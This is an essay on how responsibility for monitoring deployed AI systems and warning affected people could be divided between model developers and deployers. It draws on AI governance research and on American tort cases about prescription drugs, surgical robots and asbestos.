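# Dividing the duty to watch AI behavior between model developers and deployers

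## What watching an AI system involves, and who can do it

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and examining evidence of how it behaves after release, to find failures. Companies test their models beforehand, but in controlled settings, and some failures appear only once ordinary people start using the system. The organisation that sees those failures is often not the one that built the model. A developer builds or trains an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer puts it to use with its own staff, customers or the public. How much of the monitoring, and of the warning that should follow, a developer may leave to its deployers is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and lawyers were arguing about versions of it long before language models existed.

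Suppose a developer supplies a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text. A software firm buys access to the model and builds an assistant that answers questions about public benefits, adding written instructions, a library of the rules and a chat window. A city then licenses the assistant for its website, where residents ask whether they qualify for rent support and when the application is due. Two contracts separate the model's developer from those residents. The software firm is both the developer's customer and the city's supplier. In relation to the city, it is also a developer, of the assistant though not of the model.

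Double roles like this are common. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart who supplies whom in AI across about 9,700 organisations. It calls a firm upstream of another if it provides something the other's AI work depends on, and the same firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in the next. The map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. A city could plausibly run its assistant for years without knowing whose model it uses.

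Inconsistent use of the word "deployer" adds to the confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the software firm the deployer and the city the user, while under the EU's AI Act the city would be the deployer.

### Four tasks under one word

People use "monitoring" for almost any measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, sorts it into six kinds by subject: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. That list is good for an engineer deciding what to measure, but for deciding who is responsible, it seems more useful to divide monitoring by task: observing single events,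 pooling them across users, warning the people at risk, and correcting or withdrawing the system.

Say the benefits assistant begins telling residents that they have 60 days to apply for a payment when the rule gives them 30.

Somebody first has to notice that a resident got a wrong answer. The answer is fluent and polite, so a reader can catch the error only by checking the city's rules or learning that the resident's claim failed. The person most likely to notice is a caseworker in the benefits office, some weeks later. Software does part of this job. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: automated filters screen prompts and answers, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and others periodically go through the stored logs. But the filters look for harmful or forbidden content, and a wrong deadline doesn't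 look like either. Even in cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents that Yan and colleagues studied in 2025, a figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite as a sign of gaps in automated coverage. The share may well be higher for bad advice about benefits.

One wrong deadline could be a fluke, but ten in four cities, all starting in the same week, point to a common cause. Someone has to compare them to notice the pattern. The city can pool only its own residents' complaints. The software firm can compare complaints from all the cities it serves, and the developer can compare them across all the model's customers, provided that the complaints reach it. Outsiders also pool incidents in public databases built from news reports and submissions, but these are slow. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered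 9,001 AI incidents from three such databases. Among incidents with both dates known, the median time between the start of the harm and the public record was 117 days, much longer than a 30-day deadline.

Who an organisation can warn depends largely on whose contact details it has. The city can write to residents who logged in, but can reach anonymous ones only through a notice on its website. The software firm can warn the cities. The developer can warn its business customers, but probably doesn't know who the residents are. A warning from the developer therefore has to go through the software firm and the city before it reaches anyone who missed a payment, and either can fail to pass it on.

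To correct a fault, the city can take the assistant down the same day, and the software firm can rewrite the instructions or load the right rules. If the fault is in the model, only the developer can retrain it, and withdrawing it would cut off every other customer too. One organization can easily have the power to stop a system while another has the knowledge that would justify stopping it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, therefore calls for clearly defined authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application, and for agreed handoffs between model developers, platform providers and deployers during an incident.

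Some fields have begun to split the work. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track the system's stability and any drift in its behaviour, while the organisations that adopt a professional tool check whether it is safe in the clinical workflow. This division is reasonable, but combining what each side observes is harder because each organisation keeps its own records. The paper acknowledges that these silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

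### What the developer knows and what the city knows

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows or can observe something relevant that another cannot. In the textbook example, the seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer. With AI systems, the developer and the deployer each know or can observe things that the other cannot.

The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model did in tests, when one version replaced another, and what many customers have complained about. It has at best a rough idea of what the city's assistant is for. The city knows the assistant's purpose and the people involved, and it can find out what happened to them afterwards, such as a refused claim, an appeal or perhaps an eviction. But it may not know about a weakness that the developer recorded a year earlier. Reed and colleagues add that the firms in the middle are often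 smaller and less technically capable than the developer, even though they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, and conclude that nobody has a complete picture of the system.

This problem gets worse over time. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a provider can change a system without telling the deployer. The city might test the assistant carefully in March and be running a different version by June, while still keeping the March results on file.

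Some faults are invisible to any one party working alone. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's input. Each organisation in the supply chain can add its own instructions but can see only those. Suppose the developer's instructions call for short answers and the software firm's call for a deadline in every answer. Together they might produce an answer that gives a deadline but omits its exceptions, though either instruction is harmless alone. Testing can also miss such faults. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticises current evaluations for examining models or finished applications while missing the components in between and how they interact.

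When such a fault does surface, an observer often cannot tell whether it comes from the model, the deployer's changes or misuse. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that without a record of who uses which model, developers and deployers may each deflect the blame while the harm continues. In hiring software, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), each party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates. The paper recommends contracts that specify who fixes bias in the training data and who fixes bias in the configuration. Such contracts would help only where someone can tell which of the two caused the bias.

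The obvious remedy is for everyone to share what they know, but there are decent reasons not to. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of how open developers are, which found that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer watches and passes the information on. Activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may block sharing altogether. For example, residents tell a benefits assistant about their income, illnesses and marriages, and most would probably prefer that the developer not be able to read this. Whether it can depends on whether the model runs on the developer's servers, a cloud company's or the customer's own.

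But much of what the developer needs is less private than a transcript. A report such as "Wrong deadline for this payment, since about 3 June" would be enough to start an inquiry. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Brown (2023) writes that a public body needs information about how its supplier developed the system, so that it can meet its own legal duties, and a way to report problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them.

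### How much of this happens in 2026

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence from systems in use into data on where companies have built models into products, data on how people use those products, and data on harms and other effects. In the benefits case, these would be roughly the developer's customer list, the software firm's chat logs and the city's file of refused claims. The paper lists linking the three as an open problem and describes current practice as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. Organisations also have no standard way to list the outside components they depend on, or to record who is responsible where one firm's product meets another's, which is where Ziosi and colleagues see blind spots forming.

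Developers' published policies are uneven. Sidhu and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly provided channels for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered "downstream attribution", as the comparison calls it. NVIDIA embeds watermarks that let others trace an output to its models, and Microsoft sells customers tools for monitoring their own applications. A company may do more than it publishes, but a city that wanted to know what its supplier's supplier was watching for would have little else to read. The same paper lists the question of how the different parties should share responsibility for monitoring as an unsolved problem.

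Finding an anomaly doesn't settle how to respond to it, either. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. One complaint from the workshops was that nobody had a clear plan for what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly.

Companies seldom report their own incidents where outsiders could check. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that listed companies make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. The filings need cover only what a reasonable investor would find important, so a company may have told its customers about an incident without including it in a filing. A deployer therefore probably cannot learn of a supplier's failures by reading its filings.

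In the same study, two language models independently identified the provider and deployer of each system in a sample of the incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 for the provider and between 0.66 and 0.84 for the deployer. Even after an incident, with news reports available, it is harder to tell who was using a system than who made it.

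### Having to look and having to speak

Where practice leaves a gap, an injured person may turn to tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever is responsible for harm they have suffered, usually for money. Most claims over accidents are for negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was, though the claimant must still prove the defect and its link to the injury. With regulation, a legislature or agency writes rules in advance, and a public authority can enforce them with orders or fines whether or not anyone sues.

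These routes treat ignorance differently, which matters because knowledge is so scattered here. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions people took against it. This gives a company a strong reason to question whether it wants to know about a risk.

A duty to warn is a legal duty to tell people about a product's known or knowable dangers. A duty to investigate is a duty to look for those dangers by testing, reading complaints and asking customers what went wrong. If the software firm receives ten complaints about the deadline and tells none of its cities, it has failed to warn. Under a rule that counted only actual knowledge, the firm would be legally safer if it had never set up an address for complaints. Including knowable dangers prevents this, because a court can then ask what the firm should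 have known, which makes some investigation part of the duty to warn.

The hard part is deciding how much investigation to require. A warning takes only a letter or a notice on a screen, but an investigation has no natural end while the product is in use, and it may need records that belong to someone else. A law can therefore sensibly assign the two duties to different parties, and the power to shut the system off to a third. For the benefits assistant, the city could collect reports of failures and the developer could tell its other customers about them. As with any product that passes through several hands, the dispute is about who could see the danger, who had to look for it, who had to warn others, and who could stop it.

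## Prescription drugs and surgical robots: when warning the doctor is enough

American courts have argued over these questions for decades in cases about prescription drugs. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must warn anyone its product could foreseeably endanger, not just the immediate buyer. Prescription drugs and medical devices are an exception. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, their maker generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. An intermediary is a person or firm between a supplier and those its product could harm, and the doctor is a "learned" one because of medical training.

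The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, a case the drug company lost in 1966 in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, Sterling's brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years. The drug worked well against arthritis, but it destroyed cells in the retina in a small percentage of patients, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. A British medical journal published the first article on the condition in October 1959, almost a year after Cornish started on the drug. In 1960 Sterling added possible retinal damage to its product card, an information sheet that its salesmen gave to doctors, but the jury heard testimony suggesting that doctors seldom looked at those cards. Sterling wrote to every doctor in January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking Aralen with her sight permanently damaged.

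Sterling argued that it owed no warning to the few people with an unusual sensitivity, and cited cases about products sold over the counter. The judges thought those cases were different. An allergy label on such a product doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know she has the allergy. But a doctor who knows the early symptoms of eye damage can look for them and stop the drug, especially when the damage comes on slowly, as it did here. So the doctor's involvement was originally a reason to require a warning that might otherwise have been useless. Later courts have mostly used it to limit what a manufacturer owes.

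### Why courts trust the doctor

Warning the doctor can be enough partly because it takes training to work out what the population-wide risks in a drug's leaflet mean for one person with a weak kidney and three other prescriptions. The doctor also knows the patient. Mondaq's *What The Rule Is And How It Applies* quotes a federal appeals court in Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories (1974), which described the choice of a drug as an "individualized medical judgment" based on knowledge of both the patient and the medicine. The same guide gives another reason, which is that medical ethics require doctors to make that judgment free of the manufacturer's control.

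The prescriber also controls access, since a patient can't lawfully get the drug without a prescription and the prescriber can refuse to write one. The manufacturer may have no practical way to reach the patient.

The doctrine also leaves the patient someone to sue if the doctor keeps quiet about a risk. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out that the doctor takes on the duty to pass on the warning, and that patients can enforce this duty through informed consent law and malpractice law, which covers careless treatment by professionals.

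### Where the reasons fail

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he showed symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months earlier the US Surgeon General had reported that this vaccine, which contained live virus, seemed to cause less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. Wyeth, the maker, told the medical society that ran the clinics about the report and put extracts from it in a leaflet with each bottle of 100 doses. But West Yellowstone had no doctor, and the pharmacist who gave out the vaccine hadn't read the leaflet or been told about the risk.

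In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Judge Merrill held that warning the medical society was not enough. The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but the clinic gave it to everyone who came, and no doctor weighed the risk for each person. Davis could reasonably have taken the vaccine or refused it. The Surgeon General's committee expected about 0.9 cases per million among people over 20 that year, so his chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about the same as his chance of catching it from the vaccine. The society could reasonably decide that the clinics were good for the public, but it couldn't make that choice for each person. Merrill therefore required the manufacturer to see that warnings reached the consumer, either by warning consumers itself or by obliging the purchaser to do so.

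One of Wyeth's own salesmen had managed the campaign, which counted against the company because it knew nobody was passing the warning on. Judge Hamlin dissented, writing that Wyeth had told the medical society about the danger and the society had then decided to go ahead. A developer could make a similar argument about a deployer that had read its documentation.

Another federal appeals court followed this reasoning in Reyes. There, according to LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*, a nurse at a county clinic had read the leaflet but didn't warn the patient, and no doctor was present. The exception doesn't cover every vaccine. In 1989 New Jersey's highest court applied the ordinary doctrine to the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

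Courts divided more sharply over contraceptives, because a doctor prescribed them. Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho's birth control pills in 1973. Three years later she had a stroke that killed about a fifth of her brain tissue. Ortho's booklet mentioned blood clots in the brain but never used the word "stroke", and she testified that she would have refused the pills if she had known. The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her doctor but not her. The trial judge ruled for Ortho, because the usual doctrine requires the manufacturer to warn only the doctor.

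In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the highest court of Massachusetts restored the jury's verdict. Justice Abrams's opinion began with the principle behind the doctrine, that a manufacturer may rely on an intermediary only where the reliance is reasonable. This depends on how serious the risk is, how reliable the intermediary is and how hard it would be to reach people directly. Healthy women usually choose the pill themselves from several methods, with the doctor in a fairly passive role. MacDonald saw her doctor once a year and had the stroke eleven months after her last visit. Ortho could easily reach users in writing, and federal rules already required it to put a warning on the dispenser.

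Most courts have refused to make this exception for contraceptive pills. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in MacDonald, listed 13 earlier decisions that applied the ordinary doctrine to the pills and found only one that did not. The Illinois Supreme Court also refused the exception in Martin v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1996), even though a federal regulation required the makers to warn women directly.

New Jersey made an exception for advertising. Norplant, another Wyeth product, consisted of six small capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's arm to prevent pregnancy for up to five years. The women who sued said that from 1991 Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, praising its convenience without mentioning the pain and scarring that could follow removal. They cited a study in which 40% of women experienced pain. The lower courts dismissed their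 claims because a doctor still had to decide whether to implant the capsules. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999), Justice O'Hern wrote that a manufacturer making direct claims to consumers should not be "unqualifiedly relieved" of the duty to warn them. A company that advertises to patients will find it hard to argue that it can't warn them too.

The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt an advertising exception in Centocor v. Hamilton (2012). The patient had watched the maker's video only after her doctor prescribed the drug, so the facts were weaker than in the New Jersey case. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl (2007), where Chief Justice Davis held that drug makers owe consumers the same duty to warn as any other manufacturer. The state legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016.

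Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law written by judges, lawyers and academics, the maker of a drug or device should warn the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It should warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers won't be in that position. This principle is worded in a way that could apply outside medicine. Under it, a medical licence isn't enough to justify relying on a provider, and the decision depends heavily on what the manufacturer knows about the provider's ability to reduce the risk.

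### Passing on a warning and finding a danger

All these cases were disputes over who had to tell the patient about a known danger. Under the judges' reasoning, the manufacturer is still responsible for finding the danger.

Sterling tried to shift some of that responsibility to Cornish's doctors, arguing that they had negligently failed to keep up with the medical literature, including Sterling's own. The Eighth Circuit found this defence without merit, though it would have been a respectable one if watching for new dangers had been the doctors' job. The jury had to decide whether Sterling knew, or should have known, about the eye damage in time to warn the doctors, and whether it made reasonable efforts to do so. If it hadn't made those efforts, it was liable whatever the doctors had done.

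Merrill's opinion in Davis also covers dangers that appear only after a product is on sale. Wyeth could not have warned of the risk when it first sold the vaccine, because nobody knew of it. The duty to warn arose when further experience revealed the danger. Even O'Connor, who wanted to keep the doctor's role in full, gave manufacturers the job of compiling data on how their drugs perform. He thought doctors were better at explaining those data to a particular patient.

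That division of labour makes sense given what doctors and manufacturers can each see. A doctor whose one patient on Aralen is losing their sight can't easily tell whether the cause is the drug, another illness or age. The manufacturer can compare reports from thousands of doctors, but it depends on those doctors to notice the problem and report it. Manufacturers aren't always the first to see a pattern. With the polio vaccine, a committee of state and territorial health officers compared cases and concluded that the vaccine was causing some of them.

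None of these courts had to rule directly on whether a doctor must search for unknown dangers. The judges' reasoning suggests that the doctrine doesn't transfer this task to the doctor, though she might still have a separate duty to report what she sees.

The US Supreme Court gave the clearest statement of the manufacturer's continuing role in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug, by a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her forearm. The label warned of the danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid the method. Wyeth argued that a state jury could not find fault with the label because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, had approved it.

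The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times and must keep the warnings adequate while the drug is on the market. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. The trial record contained at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection had led to gangrene and an amputation, and Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967. As the cases accumulated, Stevens wrote, the company could have analysed them and added a stronger warning.

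Levine was about a regulator's approval rather than a doctor's role, so it doesn't settle how manufacturers and doctors should divide the work. But it shows why a manufacturer's responsibility for a warning should continue after the regulator approves it. A single clinic would probably see at most one such amputation, and would have little reason to blame the label rather than its own technique.

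### The surgeon knew, but the hospital had no warning of its own

A warning can also reach the right professional and still miss an organisation that needs it. Fred Taylor had prostate cancer, and in September 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten removed his prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State using the da Vinci System, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon remotely controls instruments that enter the patient's body through small cuts. Bildsten had done between 80 and 100 prostate removals by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was the first he did with the robot unsupervised. Experts at the trial said that surgeons do not become confident with the machine until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

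Intuitive had given Bildsten quite specific warnings, and he departed from them:

| Intuitive's advice to surgeons | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | His was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | He had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | Bildsten did not, because of Taylor's weight |
| Start with simple cases when working unsupervised | Bildsten knew Taylor was not an ideal candidate |

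During the operation, Bildsten discovered a tear in Taylor's rectum. Taylor then suffered respiratory and kidney failure and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death. His widow, Josette Taylor, continued the lawsuit. Bildsten, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

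But hospitals also credential doctors, which means deciding who may perform which procedures there. Harrison cleared surgeons for the robot after two supervised operations, the minimum that Intuitive required. One other hospital in the state required three, and another required four. Josette Taylor argued that Intuitive should have warned Harrison too, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so.

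In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the state's Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens started from Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the product, so the warnings should have gone to the hospital. A warning to the surgeon could not replace them, because a surgeon is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient, not between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital itself stands between the surgeon and the machine. Owens added that an airline needs a copy of the aircraft manual even if the pilots already have one.

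This reasoning seems right about how the information would be passed on. Doctors expect to explain risks to patients, but a surgeon has no comparable duty to brief the people deciding whether he is ready to operate, and he may have some reason to play the risks down.

The Washington State Hospital Association filed a brief supporting Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Owens accepted that the physician knows best about treatment but noted that hospitals have their own legal duty to oversee the competence of their medical staff. One likely reason hospitals would oppose a rule that gets them more safety information is that a hospital with a warning on file has to act on it, and if it doesn't, a patient's lawyer can later ask why.

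Justice Madsen, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but thought only the hospital could sue over a breach. In her view, a patient could not recover damages for breach of a duty owed to someone else, particularly after settling her claims against the hospital. This would have left the duty largely unenforced, since a hospital that has settled may have little interest in suing its supplier over a warning.

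Yeary (2017), on a blog about drug and device litigation, called the decision bizarre and the duty to warn hospitals unprecedented. The duty rests on the wording of one state's statute, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. But the Restatement's category of health-care providers in a position to reduce the risk could arguably include a hospital that decides who may use a machine. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) objected that the majority never explained how a warning to the hospital could have helped Taylor.

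A hospital that knew Intuitive's criteria could have required a surgeon's first unsupervised patients to meet them, and Taylor would not have qualified. But Harrison had settled for the minimum amount of supervised practice, so a warning might not have changed anything. The court also held that the trial judge could let the jury treat Bildsten's carelessness as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's fault and the injury. So even if Intuitive failed to warn the hospital, it might not have had to pay.

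### AI that advises a doctor, and AI that advises a patient

To apply the doctrine to AI, Etkin and Joralemon consider whether a clinician stands between the system and the patient. In one arrangement, the AI informs a doctor, who decides what to do before anything reaches the patient. For example, software in a patient's electronic record might flag a dangerous combination of drugs. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still protect the developer here from claims that it failed to warn patients, although they note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can be a real intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see.

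A doctor can cope with a product she doesn't fully understand if its maker tells her what signs of failure to look for and she has time to respond. Nobody could predict which patients would go blind on chloroquine, but the Eighth Circuit still thought doctors could protect them by looking for symptoms and stopping the drug.

A language model may fail without any visible sign. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on AI and misdiagnosis, notes that a model can produce fluent but invented evidence, and that a clinician at work is less able than the developer to detect this. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is better placed to judge. How far that assumption fails probably depends on the task. A doctor can check a drug interaction alert against a reference book in a minute, but to check a summary of a 400-page medical record she would have to read the record, which would leave little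 point in having the summary. This matters for the proposal in Congress to give developers immunity when professionals use their AI, since being a professional doesn't mean that the user could have caught the error.

A clinician may also lack a prescribing doctor's independence. *Beyond Automation*, which proposes a framework for medical responsibility when AI is involved, finds the analogy strained when proper oversight depends on organisational and technical arrangements that the clinician does not control. A hospital may choose the tool, set how often it raises an alert and decide how many patients each doctor sees. A doctor with six minutes per patient may not have time to work out whether to reject the AI's suggestion, even though she has the right to. By the reasoning in Taylor, the developer should then warn the hospital as well, because the hospital controls the conditions of use.

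In Etkin and Joralemon's other arrangement, the AI advises patients directly, with no clinician in between. The reason for protecting the developer then no longer applies, and the developer has a duty to warn the patient. They add that courts have not settled which kind of legal claim should apply to these developers. They cite a survey of 2,406 American adults, published in 2024, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of what it told them. In a 2026 poll they also cite, about one in three adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Some of the alarming error rates in their article come from 2024 and 2025 studies of older models, but the legal point doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. Wyeth had a duty to warn even though its vaccine harmed fewer than one person in a million.

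The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI might itself count as the learned intermediary between a drug maker and a patient. The firm reasons that the doctrine depends on the doctor knowing more about medicines than the patient does, and that an AI could know more too. This is a fair argument about expertise, and it gets stronger as the models improve. But an AI owes the patient no professional duty. If a drug maker could meet its duty to warn by informing a chatbot, a patient who never received the warning would have nobody to hold responsible unless she had a claim against the company behind the chatbot.

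Etkin and Joralemon also expect some of the work to fall on doctors who had no part in choosing the AI. They argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. Doctors already have to ask what a patient is taking, but they don't routinely ask about drugs the patient recently stopped on a chatbot's advice. The article cites a survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. The extra question takes little effort and could catch a dangerous mistake. But like Cornish's doctors, a doctor who hears about one bad answer is poorly placed to know whether thousands of other people are getting it too.

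Outside medicine, most deployers are more like the medical society in Idaho than like a doctor. In the city with the benefits assistant, caseworkers know the rules and can look up a resident's file, which gives them some of a doctor's expertise and knowledge of the person. But the assistant answers residents, including anonymous ones, before any caseworker sees the question. The city decided once, for everybody, that the tool was worth having. It probably knows little about how the underlying model fails, and it may be reluctant to tell residents to distrust an assistant it has paid for and announced. Courts have a separate rule for expert commercial buyers, which developed around industrial materials such as asbestos, but a city buying a chatbot may not be an expert either.

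Merrill's opinion in Davis suggests that the developer could require the software firm, by contract, to make the city put a plain warning in the chat window, or could build the warning into the product. The developer would also have to pay attention to whether anyone was giving the warning, since Wyeth was in trouble partly because it knew its warnings were not getting through.

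## Raw asbestos sold to an expert manufacturer

When the intermediary is a company rather than a doctor, American courts apply a related rule, which many call the sophisticated purchaser doctrine and California calls the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. It sometimes lets a supplier rely on a buyer that knows the product well to warn other people. California's highest court adopted the rule in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), but the supplier still lost the case.

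During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. A South African mining company shipped the asbestos straight to Johns-Manville's plants, so Special Electric earned its commission without handling the material. Johns-Manville was the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States, and it owned a huge asbestos mine in Quebec. It had known about the health hazards since the 1930s, had its own research department and didn't look to suppliers for advice on safe handling. The plaintiffs' epidemiologist was not aware of any American company that knew more about asbestos.

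Johns-Manville made a cement pipe called Transite. The formula didn't include crocidolite, but the Long Beach plant mixed in scrap from other products, which left traces of crocidolite in the pipe. Johns-Manville sold the pipe to a distributor, which sold it to Pyramid Pipe & Supply. William Webb, who worked in Pyramid's warehouse and drove a truck, handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979. It left a dusty residue and had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

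Webb and his wife sued several companies. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. It awarded Webb $900,000 against Special Electric, according to *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016). La Fetra's organisation had filed a brief supporting the supplier. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and the California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict. Special Electric was therefore liable for its share, even though the jury placed far more of the blame on Johns-Manville, its expert customer.

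### What the supplier has to prove

The California test has two parts. First, the supplier must have given the buyer an adequate warning, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Second, the supplier must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people further down the chain. Because this is a defence, the supplier must prove both parts.

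Special Electric had trouble with the first part. Johns-Manville required its suppliers to put a caution label about asbestos dust on every bag, but a supervisor at Long Beach recalled that the crocidolite bags had no labels until the early 1980s. Special Electric argued that a company like Johns-Manville didn't need a warning. The California Supreme Court accepted that Johns-Manville knew the dangers of asbestos in general, but found no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. Johns-Manville's Quebec mine produced chrysotile, the common form. One trial expert thought crocidolite was five times as dangerous as chrysotile, and another thought it was 500 times as toxic. At least one Special Electric salesman had been telling customers that crocidolite was the safer kind.

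Special Electric also failed the second part. A supplier must have actually relied on the buyer to give the warning, and can't satisfy this by pointing out years later that somebody else could have given it. The court recognised that direct proof of reliance may be hard to find decades after a sale, so a jury may infer it from how the two companies dealt with each other, but Special Electric had offered no evidence to support that inference. A former Johns-Manville employee also testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers about asbestos before the mid-1970s, which made it unlikely to warn a truck driver at another firm.

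Special Electric never asked for a jury instruction on the defence, and the court decided only that the evidence did not establish it as a matter of law. A better-prepared supplier might have won, even with Johns-Manville as the buyer. A developer that wants to use this defence should probably start collecting evidence at the time of sale, such as a contract that says who warns users and a record that it asked how the customer warns them.

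### When relying on the buyer is reasonable

The court took three factors from the Restatement, much like those the Massachusetts court had used for birth control pills. The gravity of the risk includes how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. A supplier of an extremely dangerous material may have to do more than send a warning, for instance by asking the buyer how it warns its own customers.

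Courts also consider how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on. They judge this by what a reasonable supplier would have known about the buyer, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking. They can consider how much the buyer knows about the hazard, its reputation for care, and whether it is willing and able to warn people. The buyer's financial incentives matter too, because a manufacturer may keep quiet about an ingredient if a warning would make its product harder to sell. The software firm behind the benefits assistant has a similar reason not to tell cities that the model sometimes invents deadlines.

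A supplier can generally assume that a buyer will obey the law, including California's requirement that manufacturers warn their customers about known and knowable dangers. But the supplier can't ignore facts it knows that point to a substantial risk that the buyer will stay silent or that the warning won't reach users, as Wyeth did with the polio vaccine.

The last factor is whether the supplier could have warned people directly. Raw materials often arrive in tank trucks or railway cars, where buyers of the finished product will never see a warning label. Some older California courts considered little else. In one case, a company that supplied sulphuric acid for a drain cleaner escaped liability because it had no control over the packaging. Since Webb, courts still count this difficulty in the supplier's favor, but it doesn't decide the case by itself.

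The supplier did win in *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc.* (1990), an earlier California appeal that the Webb court used to illustrate the rule. Cathy Persons fell in deep powder at Mammoth Mountain in January 1981, wearing her own boots and rented skis. The Salomon bindings should have released her boots but didn't, and the fall injured her left knee. Her boots were made of a thermoplastic that created too much friction in those bindings unless treated with silicone. Salomon knew this, and the jury heard evidence that it had warned the rental shop through technical manuals and certification courses, which also covered how to recognise and treat the boots.

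Persons argued that Salomon should have put a warning sticker on the bindings. Justice Scotland explained that this wouldn't have worked because a skier who read the sticker still wouldn't have known whether it applied to her boots. Persons's own expert testified that even he would have trouble picking out thermoplastic boots in a shop, and the test he would have used needed a special measuring device. The shop's technician had the boots in front of him and was trained to check them. The shop was also legally responsible to its customers for the equipment it rented out.

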